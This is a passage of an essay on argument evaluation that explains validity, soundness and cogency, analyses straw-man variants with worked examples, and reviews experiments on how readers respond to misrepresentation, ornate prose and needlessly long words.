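# Straw men and purple prose as tests of an argument, and whether style can be separated from soundness

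## What makes an argument good, and what a test of it can show

Readers look for straw men and purple prose when they judge argumentative writing. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position, which an author attacks in place of the real one. Purple prose is writing so ornate that it distracts from what it says. Teachers, editors and reviewers object to both, and many readers take either as a reason to distrust the argument. People now judge text written by language models in the same way.

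A straw man is a mistake in reasoning, while purple prose is at most a reason to look for one. How good a reason it is depends on how often ornate wording and bad reasoning occur together, and on whether anyone can judge the reasoning apart from the wording.

### Valid, sound, cogent, persuasive

In logic, an argument consists of a conclusion and the premises offered in support of it. It is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can consist entirely of absurd statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold; anything made of gold can travel through time; therefore every toaster can travel through time. An invalid argument is harder to spot when its premises and conclusion are all true. An example is: every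 pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives there; therefore he is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument was still invalid, because the same reasoning would show that a gardener who lived at the Vatican was a pope.

A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, which guarantees a true conclusion. Soundness can be hard to recognise. The same entry gives this example of a sound argument: every tiger is a mammal; no mammal has scales; therefore no tiger has scales. But the pangolin is a mammal, and scales cover most of its body. The second premise is false, so the argument is valid but unsound, and nothing in its plain wording shows this. Its conclusion is still true. The entry itself notes that a flaw in an argument does not show that the conclusion is false, so an argument can fail a test and still have a true conclusion.

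Most everyday arguments don't guarantee their conclusions. If a forecaster with a good record gives a 95% chance of rain tomorrow, it is reasonable to conclude that it will rain, but tomorrow may still be dry. Philosophers call such arguments "cogent". In *Arguing Forever?*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1997) calls an argument cogent when its premises are rationally acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion and, taken together, good grounds for it. A cogent argument can have a false conclusion in two ways. One of its premises may agree with all the known evidence and with expert opinion and still be false. Or the premises may be true and support the conclusion without entailing it. So two people can have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions.

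The open textbook chapter *Introduction: soundness and cogency* requires every premise of a good argument to be true, which Govier does not. I think her standard is better for judging prose, because a reader can usually tell whether a premise is reasonable to accept but often cannot find out whether it is true.

Persuasiveness is how far a text moves readers towards its conclusion, or how far they say it does. The two measures can disagree, since a reader may call an essay convincing and keep her original opinion. Aristotle remarked in the *Rhetoric*, in the fourth century BC, that a statement is persuasive because there is somebody whom it persuades, whereas an argument can be sound without persuading anyone. Cogency lies between persuasiveness and soundness, because it depends on the audience but concerns what ought to persuade them, not what does. Vorobej (2009), in *Cogency*, defines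 a cogent argument as one "by which you ought to be persuaded", given who you are and what the context is.

An argument can be sound or persuasive without being both. "The Earth goes round the Sun; therefore the Earth goes round the Sun" is sound but persuades nobody, because anyone who doubts the conclusion doubts the premise just as much. Arguments that do give reasons can also fail to persuade. Govier points out that an audience may reject true premises, and that even mathematical proofs do not always convince. Many people reason about remedies in the form "I took the tablets, and within a week my cold had gone; so the tablets cured it." This argument is unsound and not even cogent, because colds usually clear up in about a week anyway.

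### What does the persuading

Aristotle held that a speech persuades through its reasoning, the character the speaker displays, and the emotion it stirs in the audience. Only the reasoning bears directly on soundness. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither condition depends on who is speaking or how the audience feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* describes argument as the only "probative" means of the three, since only argument has premises and a conclusion and so can directly support the speaker's point.

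Aristotle says that a speaker who persuades through character must use the speech itself to appear intelligent, virtuous and well disposed towards the audience, but need not actually have these qualities. Emotion persuades by altering judgement. Given the same evidence, a juror who feels friendly towards the accused sees a small offence or none, while an angry juror sees a serious one.

An argument that persuades through its reasoning may still be unsound. Aristotle's category of persuasion through argument includes apparent proof as well as proof, and a fallacy that nobody notices persuades as well as a valid inference does. The speaker's character can also be relevant. The book chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument* stresses that people often have to accept claims on trust because they lack the experience or expertise to check them. In those cases, the speaker's trustworthiness affects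 how acceptable a premise is, and therefore how cogent the argument is for that audience, but not whether the premise is true.

Emotion is the disputed case, and Aristotle seems to take both sides. In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* he compares stirring a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but in the second he accepts emotion as a proper part of the art. Some earlier scholars blamed a second author or a clumsy editor for the inconsistency. Several recent ones think Aristotle is criticizing only stock emotional appeals unrelated to the case in the first chapter. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that Aristotle saw rhetoric throughout as a skill in offering listeners proper grounds for conviction. This view has some merit. Aristotle defines anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who makes an audience angry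 by showing that such a slight occurred has told them something relevant. But the claim that it occurred is a premise like any other, which a calm listener can check.

Wording can serve any of the three means of persuasion. A clear sentence helps a reader follow the reasoning, while a grand one may make its author seem learned or stir the reader's feelings. A reader who reacts to a text's style may therefore be reacting to its argument or to something else.

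### The straw man and the purple patch

Suppose that one councillor proposes a lower speed limit on residential streets, and another replies that banning cars would ruin the local shops. The reply may be perfectly correct about a ban. It could even be sound, and against someone who wanted a ban it would be a fair answer. It fails as a refutation because the first councillor proposed no such thing. (Close relatives of the straw man include attacking the feeblest of one's real opponents and inventing an opponent outright.)

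How much a straw man damages an argument depends on what else the author has argued. The logician Ralph Johnson, whose proposal Govier examines, divides an argument into two tiers. The first contains the premises and conclusion. The second, which he calls dialectical, contains the arguer's replies to objections and discussion of alternative positions, and Johnson suspects that straw men belong there. He considers an argument incomplete without an adequate second tier. Govier agrees that replies matter, but treats them as separate, supplementary arguments and denies that anyone has a duty to answer every objection.

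In Govier's view, an essay can contain a straw man and still make a cogent main case. That seems right when the main case doesn't depend on the straw man. The councillor who attacked a ban might also have had good figures showing that the present limit is safe, and the straw man would not have weakened them. But people often argue by elimination, concluding that a proposal must be right because all the alternatives fail. The failure of each alternative is then a premise of the main argument, and a straw man leaves that premise without support.

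People can misrepresent an opposing view without being dishonest. Govier reports interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about the causes of school failure, unemployment and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Between 30 and 40% could not state a theory different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. They were answering on the spot, and failing to describe any opposing view differs from describing one wrongly, but someone who can barely imagine disagreement is unlikely to represent it well.

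The "purple" in "purple prose" comes from the Roman poet Horace's *Ars Poetica*, a verse letter on how to write. He complains of poems with weighty openings that have "one or two purple patches tacked on", such as descriptions of Diana's grove, the Rhine or a rainbow. Horace's Latin is *purpureus pannus*, a piece of purple cloth. The blogger jdscott explains in *What is Purple Prose?* that purple dye was expensive, so a scrap of such cloth on an ordinary garment caught the eye at once and showed that it was only a patch.

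Horace objected to fine description only when it did not belong to the whole. In another translation of his poem, the next remark reads "For such things there is a place, but not just now", and he goes on to mock a painter who is good at cypresses and puts one into a picture of a shipwreck. The modern phrase "purple prose" has widened to cover ornament that runs all through a text, but it still describes a fault of writing, and an argument with that fault can still be sound. This one is sound, though dreadfully written: "The square, that four-walled fortress of geometry, has four sides; the triangle, slender and proud, has never known a fourth; and so, though empires crumble, no square shall ever be a triangle."

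### Faults and cues

A straw man is a fault, and finding one in a refutation is enough to show that the refutation has failed. Purple prose is a cue, a visible feature from which readers infer a quality they cannot see directly. Aristotle distinguished signs in much the same way. A fever is an infallible sign of illness, but fast breathing is a fallible sign of fever because people also breathe fast for other reasons.

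Faults and cues also differ in how readers find them. A reader can see ornate wording on the page, but to confirm a straw man, the reader has to know what the opponent actually argued, which usually means consulting another text. Until then, the reader can only suspect a straw man from a cue, such as opponents who sound implausibly stupid. A confirmed straw man can also be a cue about the rest of the essay, since an author who misreports one source may have misreported others.

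Passing either test is weak evidence that an argument is sound, because an essay can avoid straw men or purple prose and still have false premises.

### How much a cue is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a cue. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue | bad argument) / P(cue | good argument)

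The prior odds are the odds, before anyone looks for the cue, that the argument is bad, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(cue | bad argument) is the share of bad arguments that show the cue, and P(cue | good argument) is the share of good arguments that show it. "Bad" can mean unsound or not cogent, as long as it means the same thing throughout.

In this invented example, 40% of the arguments in a collection are bad, so the prior odds that an argument is bad are 40 to 60, or 2/3. One cue appears in 50% of the bad arguments and 10% of the good ones. Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio of 5 gives posterior odds of 10/3, so an argument with the cue has a 77% chance of being bad. A weaker cue appears in 30% of the bad arguments and 20% of the good ones. Its ratio is 1.5, which gives posterior odds of 1, or a 50% chance.

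The same rule applies when the cue is absent, using the shares of bad and good arguments that lack it. The stronger cue is absent from 50% of bad arguments and 90% of good ones, so its absence lowers the chance that an argument is bad from 40% to 27%. The weaker cue is absent from 70% of bad arguments and 80% of good ones, so its absence lowers that chance only to 37%.

| Cue (invented figures) | Share of bad arguments with it | Share of good arguments with it | Chance of a bad argument if present | Chance of a bad argument if absent |
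|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |
| Weaker | 30% | 20% | 50% | 37% |

Counting cases shows more clearly how little the weaker cue helps. Out of 1,000 arguments, 400 are bad and 600 are good, and 120 in each group show the cue. A reader who rejects every argument with the cue rejects as many good arguments as bad ones and keeps 280 bad ones.

A cue's usefulness depends on the ratio, which may be close to 1 even for a feature that most bad arguments share, if most good arguments share it too. The chance that an argument showing the cue is bad also depends on how common bad arguments are. In a collection where only 10% of the arguments are bad, the stronger cue raises the chance to 36%, so most of the arguments that show it are good. Multiplying the ratios of several cues works only if the cues occur independently of one another among the bad arguments and among the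 good ones. Long words and long sentences, for instance, may well come from the same habit of writing, so counting both would count much of the same evidence twice.

The hardest part is measuring the two shares, because somebody has to sort the arguments into good and bad by a method that ignores the cue. If the judges mark ornate arguments down for being ornate, ornament will seem to predict bad reasoning however good the reasoning is.

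## Straw men: how they work, how to check for them, and whether readers notice

A reader can confirm a straw man by comparing the version under attack with what the opponent said. Stevens (2021) points out in *Fooling the Victim* that nothing the attacker offers has to be faulty by itself.

The comparison shows when a critic has changed the opponent's position. It helps less when the critic quotes a real opponent accurately but picks the worst argument available, or names no opponent at all.

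### Distorting, selecting and inventing

The textbook straw man distorts a real position. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) imagine two philosophers discussing job interviews at the American Philosophical Association's eastern meeting. Philo reports that many people want the association to amend the interview system because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia answers that completely abandoning it would be undesirable, so the association should reject their suggestions. She has replaced a proposal to change the interviews with a proposal to scrap them.

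A critic can build a straw man entirely from sentences the opponent wrote, by quoting them selectively or out of context. Oswald and Lewiński, in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, list both among the usual methods, along with misquotation.

Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a form now called the weak man, in which a critic refutes the other side's weakest argument and treats the whole side as beaten. Aikin and Casey's example concerns locavorism, the movement for eating food grown nearby. Its defender says that local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, that the food doesn't have to cross a continent, and that buying it keeps local farms going. Her critic replies that the fuel saved in transport is trivial and calls the movement's claims ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered her arguments about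 fertiliser and local farms.

In a hollow man, which Aikin and Casey described in 2011, the critic invents a silly position, attributes it to a vague group and refutes it. Critics often introduce one with a phrase such as "some say", because it protects them from the charge of lying about anybody in particular. In a 2012 newspaper column, for example, Peggy Noonan wrote that some left-wing men think their support for abortion rights entitles them to use crude insults about women, but she did not identify anyone who thought so.

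The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst built a rule against straw men into pragma-dialectics, their theory of argument. The theory treats argument as a discussion meant to resolve a difference of opinion, and it classes moves that hinder this as fallacies. Under its Standpoint Rule, which Younis (2026) quotes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, people may attack only standpoints their opponents have actually taken. When someone breaks the rule, the two sides argue about different claims, and their original disagreement remains. Other theorists have extended the rule to the arguments an opponent gives for a standpoint.

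Read literally, the rule covers distortion and invention but misses some weak men. The critic of locavorism, for example, attacked a reason the locavore had really given, but then wrongly treated her whole case as refuted.

In Aikin and Casey's view, a straw man becomes fallacious when the critic uses it to end a discussion too early and to make the opponent look unfit to take part. Misrepresentation for other purposes need not be a fallacy. For example, a music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point, and logic textbooks are full of invented arguments that few sensible people would make.

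This explains the harmless cases well, but as a definition it misses some straw men. A critic might courteously misreport a proposal, refute the misreported version and invite further comment. He wouldn't have closed the discussion or insulted anyone, but he still wouldn't have refuted the actual proposal.

### Making the opponent too strong

A misrepresentation can also make a position stronger than the one its holder took. Aikin and Casey call this an "iron man" and think it is often useful. In one of their examples, a student complains that John Rawls's thought experiment about justice is impossible, because people who knew nothing about themselves could not know what they would want. The professor restates this as the objection that Rawls overlooks how social relations make people who they are. The student probably didn't mean that, but the restatement shows him how to improve his contribution.

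Improving a speaker's argument misleads readers if the improved version is presented as what the speaker said. In a television interview in January 2012, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor about his party's view that taxes should never rise. Ronald Reagan had supposedly inspired this view, yet he had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them. The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan, with the top rate of income tax dropping from 70% to 28%. Hoft's claim is much better than Cantor's, but Cantor had not made it and Stahl had not disputed it. Anyone who mistakes it for Cantor's answer will think Stahl was attacking a straw man, even though she had her facts right.

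Aikin and Casey give four situations in which strengthening an argument is a mistake. The improved version may be unlikely to be relevant or successful. The repair may take time away from more important issues. Taking the speaker seriously may encourage more bad arguments. Finally, the repair may make earlier critics appear to have attacked a straw man. The first three are reasons not to spend effort on a bad argument, and only the last concerns accuracy.

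### Checking a suspected straw man

Suppose a residents' association writes to its town council, "Pause road-building until the traffic study is done." At the next meeting, the mayor says, "The association never wants us to build another road. How would an ambulance get to the new estate?"

To check this reply, a reader should first find the association's own words and read the whole letter. The association may qualify its sentence about pausing elsewhere, or may end by saying that the town has all the roads it will ever need. Comparing the wording alone can't settle whether the reply is fair, because people commit themselves to more than they spell out. Govier's advice, which Younis quotes, is to "interpret as well as you can", taking account of irony, qualifying phrases and the surrounding material.

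The reader can then compare the two versions for scope, certainty and conditions.

| | What the association asked for | What the mayor attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No road-building for a limited time | No road-building ever |
| Certainty | Undecided whether the town needs more roads | Sure that it needs none |
| Condition | The pause ends when the study is done | None |

The change of scope is easy to see because "never" has replaced "until", but the change in certainty is easier to miss. People who ask for a study usually haven't made up their minds, or at least accept that the study might go against them. The mayor presents them as having a fixed objection to roads.

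The next step is to find out who, if anyone, wants the town never to build another road. If a small campaign group says this at every meeting, the mayor could fairly answer the group by name, but using its view to dismiss the association's request would be a weak man. If nobody in the town holds the view, attributing it to "some residents" would be a hollow man.

Finally, the reader should ask whether a better version of the request exists. Taken literally, the association's sentence would stop urgent work on a collapsed road, and it sets no deadline for the study. A supporter could fix both faults in a line. A critic who points them out has refuted the request as written, which is enough if he concludes only that it is badly drafted. If he concludes that the town has no reason to wait, he has to answer the corrected version too.

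The mayor could have made a similar point without a straw man by saying that the council had already postponed the study three times, so a pause until its completion might never end. This claim about the proposal's consequences needs evidence, but it doesn't misreport what the association wants. Critics often slide from "this would lead to X" to "they want X", so it helps to check which claim a writer has supported.

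None of these steps requires knowing the mayor's motives, since a straw man can, as Stevens notes, come from carelessness or an innocent misunderstanding. Context matters more than motives. Stevens cites work by Marcin Lewiński showing that the same interpretation can count as a straw man where participants owe each other a charitable reading, but not where nobody can expect one. For example, a reading that would be unfair in a seminar may be ordinary in a hostile cross-examination.

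### What a straw man leaves standing

The mayor has failed to refute the request for a pause, but he may still have a good main case, like the councillor who attacked a ban on cars. Suppose the mayor had also shown that one junction causes several serious accidents a year, that a planned bypass would take traffic away from it, and that the study is irrelevant to the bypass. Those facts would support building the bypass at once.

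A reader can find out what survives by deleting the straw man and rereading the argument. The accident figures would still support the bypass. An argument that the council must build now or never build again would lose its support, because it leaves out the option of waiting for the study.

Rejecting a conclusion because one argument for it fails is itself a fallacy. Logicians call it the argument from fallacy, or the fallacy fallacy. It has this form:

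This argument for C is bad. Therefore C is false.

The form is invalid because a true statement can have bad arguments in its favour, as the unsound argument about tigers and scales showed. The critic of locavorism makes this mistake if he infers from the trivial fuel savings that local food is no better than industrial food. A reader makes the same mistake if he finds the mayor's straw man and concludes from it that the town doesn't need the bypass.

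A reader should still become somewhat less confident in a conclusion when an argument for it fails. If that argument was her only reason for believing the conclusion, she should return to what she thought before she heard the argument. She needs a separate reason to disbelieve the conclusion.

### Restating the other side

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2013) offers a procedure for avoiding caricature. He calls it Rapoport's rules, after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, though Younis notes that Dennett wrote his own version from memory of their correspondence. The critic first restates the opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent would find no fault with the restatement. The critic then lists points of agreement and anything learned from the opponent, and criticises only after that.

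Under these rules the mayor might have said, "The association thinks that we may be about to build roads that the study will show we don't need, and that a wrong road costs more than a short delay." The association would probably accept this, and the mayor could then go on to the accidents at the junction. The restatement doesn't weaken his case, and it makes clear that he has to answer the claim about relative costs.

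An opponent's approval is good evidence of a fair restatement, but it can mislead. Stevens imagines a woman named Susan who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of sexual harassment. The term doesn't yet exist, and she can give her father only a confused account of what happened. He replies that every job has annoying people and that this is no reason to quit. Susan can't explain her reasons any better, so she accepts his version, agrees that it doesn't justify leaving, and asks for her job back the next day. Her father has attacked a straw man, probably without meaning to, even though Susan accepted his version. Stevens considers such cases especially harmful because the distorted version can replace the victim's own understanding of her reasons.

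Opponents can also reject a fair restatement, for instance because it mentions a commitment they would prefer to play down. And Dennett's rules give little protection against weak men, because the author of the worst argument for a policy may approve of a faithful summary of it.

Steel-manning requires the critic to answer the strongest version of the opposing position, even if the opponent never stated it. Some writers equate it with Dennett's procedure, but Younis points out that Dennett asks only for a fair and clear restatement. Someone deciding whether the council should pause road-building ought to consider the best case for a pause, wherever it comes from, but to judge the association's letter they have to judge the case the association made.

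Aikin and Casey accept that strengthening an opponent's argument can help find the truth, but add that people very often have to evaluate the particular argument someone made. A critic can usually do both by labelling the improvement: "The association doesn't say this, but its proposal would be better with an exception for urgent repairs." The label prevents the confusion that Hoft's defence of Cantor caused.

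Another weakness of steel-manning is that the critic decides what counts as strong. An economist might restate a religious objection to Sunday trading as a claim that workers need a common day of rest. The economist would consider this an improvement, but it omits the reason that mattered to the objector, the commandment to keep the Sabbath.

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which judges decide whether a critic understands an opposing view. The critic answers questions while pretending to hold that view, alongside people who really hold it, and passes if the judges cannot tell who is pretending. Caplan named the test after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human being.

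The test measures ability, so someone who can pass it may still write unfairly. The mayor might be able to pass as a member of the residents' association and still tell the meeting that the association wants no more roads. To pass, an impostor also needs to give the reasons that ordinary supporters give, including the bad ones, and a brilliant steel man might give the impostor away. The test is therefore a good way to check whether someone knows what opponents commonly think, but it reveals little about whether they have considered the best arguments opponents could make.

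Sometimes the common version of an argument is the one that most needs an answer. Aikin and Casey mention a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. In their dialogue, one speaker mocks this argument without suggesting that other opponents of gay marriage have nothing better. Aikin and Casey see no fallacy in that, and add that attacking weak arguments can be worthwhile when many people believe them. If a bad argument persuades most of the voters on one side, refuting it may do more good than refuting a version known only to philosophers.

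A critic who does this should give evidence that people hold the weak version, such as a survey or a campaign leaflet, and should conclude only what the refutation shows. If most signatories of the association's petition told a pollster that they wanted no more roads ever, the mayor could fairly say that most of them were asking for something disastrous, but he would still need to reply to the association about the pause.

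### What readers notice

In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) showed 30 short political exchanges to 20 people with left-wing views and a strong interest in politics. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply distorted the opening statement by changing its scope. In one, a speaker says the country should do more to help refugees fleeing war, and the other replies that it can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks.

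The participants were told to disregard their own opinions and rate the quality of the reason in each statement from 1 to 10. Replies containing a straw man scored 0.85 points lower, on average, than replies without one. The difference between left-wing and right-wing replies was much larger, with left-wing replies scoring 3.66 points higher. The participants then explained each rating with both statements in view. They mentioned the straw man less than half the time, and were not significantly more likely to mention it when the reply was right-wing.

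Some participants may have noticed a straw man without mentioning it. But they had to justify their low ratings of right-wing replies, and pointing out a distortion would have been an obvious way to do so. Other differences between the replies may account for part of the 0.85-point drop, because those with straw men and those without came from different exchanges on different topics.

Jennifer Schumann and her colleagues dealt with this problem by writing several replies to the same opening statement. In one of their French dialogues, Barbara says it is crucial to support young parents better because having a child brings heavy financial responsibilities. In the distorted version, Alexandre replies, "Let's raise the family allowance since it is only about the money." In the accurate version, his reason is that parents are under economic pressure. Schumann (2022) reports in *Do People Perceive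 the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* that participants in the team's earlier experiments consistently agreed less with the speaker when he misrepresented his opponent.

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, found that readers accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted the opponent's supporting argument rather than her main standpoint, and when it echoed something she had said outright rather than something she had implied. They accepted it less readily when the French word *puisque*, roughly "since", introduced it. *The linguistic formulation of fallacies matters* (2020), by the same team, examines such connectives further, and Schumann and Zufferey (2020) suggest that they make readers more alert to the speaker's attempt to persuade them.

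Lower agreement with a straw man doesn't prove that readers detected it. "It is only about the money" is less appealing than "the parents are under economic pressure", so even a reader who had never seen Barbara's statement might well prefer the second reply.

Schumann's 2022 experiments instead measured how far Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara. On a 6-point scale, readers put his agreement with her reason at 4.04 when he distorted it and 4.65 when he didn't. They noticed some difference, but still placed him on the agreeing side of the scale when he distorted her reason. This may be because he begins by endorsing her proposal in both versions, so such a mild straw man may not look like an attack.

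Younis's experiments in the journal *Argumentation* give the clearest evidence of how misrepresenting an opponent hurts a speaker. Younis preregistered three experiments, each with 200 new participants who read six dialogues about charitable giving. In each dialogue, speaker A gives two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restates A's case accurately, misrepresents it, or doesn't restate it, before giving an argument for another charity. The accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words, and B's own argument was identical in all three versions. One group rated B's trustworthiness, and another rated how reasonable B's response was. The third rated how much they agreed with the speakers and how persuasive they found them, and said which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation.

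| Average difference on a 7-point scale | Accurate restatement compared with misrepresentation | No restatement compared with misrepresentation | Accurate restatement compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Reasonableness | +0.74 | +0.67 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Agreement and felt persuasion | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
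| Choice of B's charity | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Misrepresenting A made B seem less trustworthy and less reasonable, but the penalty was moderate. B scored about 4.7 on both measures when he didn't restate A's case, and still scored slightly above the midpoint of 4 when he misrepresented it.

Restating A's case accurately brought no significant gain over saying nothing about it, so the result doesn't support the hope that Dennett's procedure would win readers' trust. But this was not a very strong test of the procedure. In a preliminary check, 81 other people rated the accurate restatements only 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy, against 2.54 for the misrepresentations. Dennett asks for a restatement that the opponent couldn't fault, and these seem to have fallen short. Younis adds that B never went on to rebut the restated arguments, and that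 Dennett and Rapoport expected the procedure to help mainly with the opponent, whereas the participants were onlookers.

The misrepresentation had no detectable effect on persuasion. Younis attributes this to readers judging B's fairness separately from the quality of B's reasons, which never changed. That would be sensible, since misrepresenting the opponent doesn't weaken B's positive case, just as it doesn't weaken the mayor's accident figures. But the margin of error allows for an effect on agreement of up to about a quarter of a point in either direction. B also didn't refute the distorted version, and a full straw man, in which the opponent appears to lose, might persuade more.

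Earlier work by George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman (2009) found that a straw man sometimes helps the person who uses it. As Younis describes the study, participants read statements from two fictitious candidates for public office, one of which either did or didn't contain a straw man, and then chose between the candidates. Across the whole sample the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when they believed it was in their own, probably because people read more carefully when an issue affects them. Younis also reports that the straw man was more persuasive to readers who like to settle on an opinion quickly, but another summary reports the opposite, so this finding needs checking against the original data.

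Participants in Younis's experiments, and in those of Seremeta and Schumann, saw the original position just before the distortion or beside it, but readers of an essay usually see only the essay. Someone who reads in a newspaper column that the residents' association wants no more roads has nothing to compare the claim with, and may conclude that the association is foolish without trusting the columnist any less. To test this directly, researchers could give some readers the column alone and others the column with the association's letter, then compare how much each group trusted the columnist and agreed with the conclusion.

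## What ornate and obscure prose does to a reader's judgement

A newspaper reader who can't check what the residents' association wrote can still see how the columnist writes. She may call the column purple because it is full of imagery, because it is hard to read, or because she can't tell what it claims. Ornament, needless difficulty and vagueness often occur together, but they affect a reader differently and make different mistakes hard to see.

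### Ornament, difficulty and vagueness

Ornament includes figures of speech, rhythm and words chosen for the feeling they carry. Readers may rate an argument higher because they enjoy its ornament, or lower because they find it tiresome. A writer can also use an image in place of evidence, as in "Our language is a garden, and a garden that nobody weeds is soon lost, so the government must keep out foreign words." Neglected gardens do fill with weeds, but the author gives no evidence that foreign words harm a language in the same way, and English has survived taking in thousands of French words.

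Ornament can also distract from a missing premise. "Since our ancestors first shared stories round a fire, people have needed a common hearth, so the library must open on Sundays" may make a reader feel warmly about libraries, but the argument still needs a premise about how many people would come on a Sunday, or what else the town could do with the money.

Prose is needlessly difficult when it uses long words, rare words or tangled sentences where simpler ones would do. A proof or a tax law may be hard to read and still be as simple as its subject allows. Needless difficulty can irritate a reader into a low opinion of the argument or persuade her that the ideas must be deep. It also uses up attention she needs to check the steps, so she may miss a shift in a word's meaning, as in this argument: "As the programme's impact upon attainment was significant, and as authorities are obliged to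 adopt programmes of significant benefit, its adoption is obligatory." In the first clause, "significant" means that the effect was probably not due to chance. In the second, it means that the benefit is large enough to matter. A programme that raises marks very slightly can be significant in the first sense but not the second.

A vague claim doesn't specify what would make it true, so each reader can fill in a version she already accepts, and an author who is challenged can retreat to a harmless one. For example, "This reform will change how the town relates to its future" has short words and little ornament, yet nothing that happened to the town could show it was false. It also gives nobody a reason to expect any particular result, such as safer roads, because it fits more dangerous roads too.

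### Long words and ease of reading

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a reader takes in a text. It depends on the wording, the print, and whether the reader has seen the sentence before. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people simple factual statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often.

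Repetition also makes statements seem truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which repeated statements were judged truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, say the effect is consistent across ages and occurs even for highly implausible statements and after a month's delay. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, say it is usually larger for ambiguous statements. But repetition, unlike an easy style, may also lead a reader to think that other people believe the claim.

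If statements seem truer when they are easy to read, long words should make a writer less convincing. Most students seem to assume the opposite. For *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

He then ran five experiments, also on Stanford undergraduates. In the first, he took extracts from personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Each reader saw one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were in that decision, which gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other experiments, readers rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The last column, calculated from the paper's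 test statistics, gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change to the text had no effect.

| What made one version harder to read | Readers | Score, easier version | Score, harder version | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in personal statements | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 with Descartes named, 4.7 without | 5.6 with Descartes named, 4.0 without | 0.06 |
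| Long words in a sociology abstract, against a simplified version | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| An awkward italic font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| Faint, streaky printing | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

Oppenheimer reports all these differences as significant at the 5% level. The figures he prints for the first two don't support that, although in the first experiment a separate correlation between complexity and rating is significant. The font result is significant only because he used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Four results pointing the same way are better evidence than any one of them, provided that he didn't leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished. So many results this close to the threshold give some reason to wonder whether he did.

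The experiment with faint printing had the opposite result, as Oppenheimer had predicted. His explanation is that readers could see that the printer was causing their difficulty and overcorrected for it. If so, a reader who notices that a text is badly written may also overcorrect and judge its argument too favourably. But only 27 people took part, and a full point on a 7-point scale is a suspiciously large effect for faint printing.

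All five experiments measured opinions of the author. A reader can think an author unintelligent and still accept the argument, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether long words make an argument less convincing.

### When difficulty impresses

In the early 1970s, an actor introduced as "Dr. Fox", with an impressive false biography, lectured on game theory and medical education. Over three sessions, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educated listeners heard a lecture made up of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. They called it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense. The study had no sensible lecture for comparison, so the actor's charm may explain most of their approval.

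The lecture gave Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, the hypothesis that unintelligible writing from a legitimate source makes its author seem more competent. He took the conclusions of four papers in management journals, one of them his own, and rewrote them to be easier. For two of the four he also wrote a harder version. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which approximates the years of schooling a reader needs:

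Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The originals scored between 14 and 17, the easy versions between 7 and 11, and the hard ones above 21. Then 32 management professors each read one version of every passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. They rated the easy version lowest for all four passages, between 0.1 and 1.7 points below the original. But they also rated both hard versions slightly below the originals, at 3.6 against 3.9 and 4.1 against 4.3.

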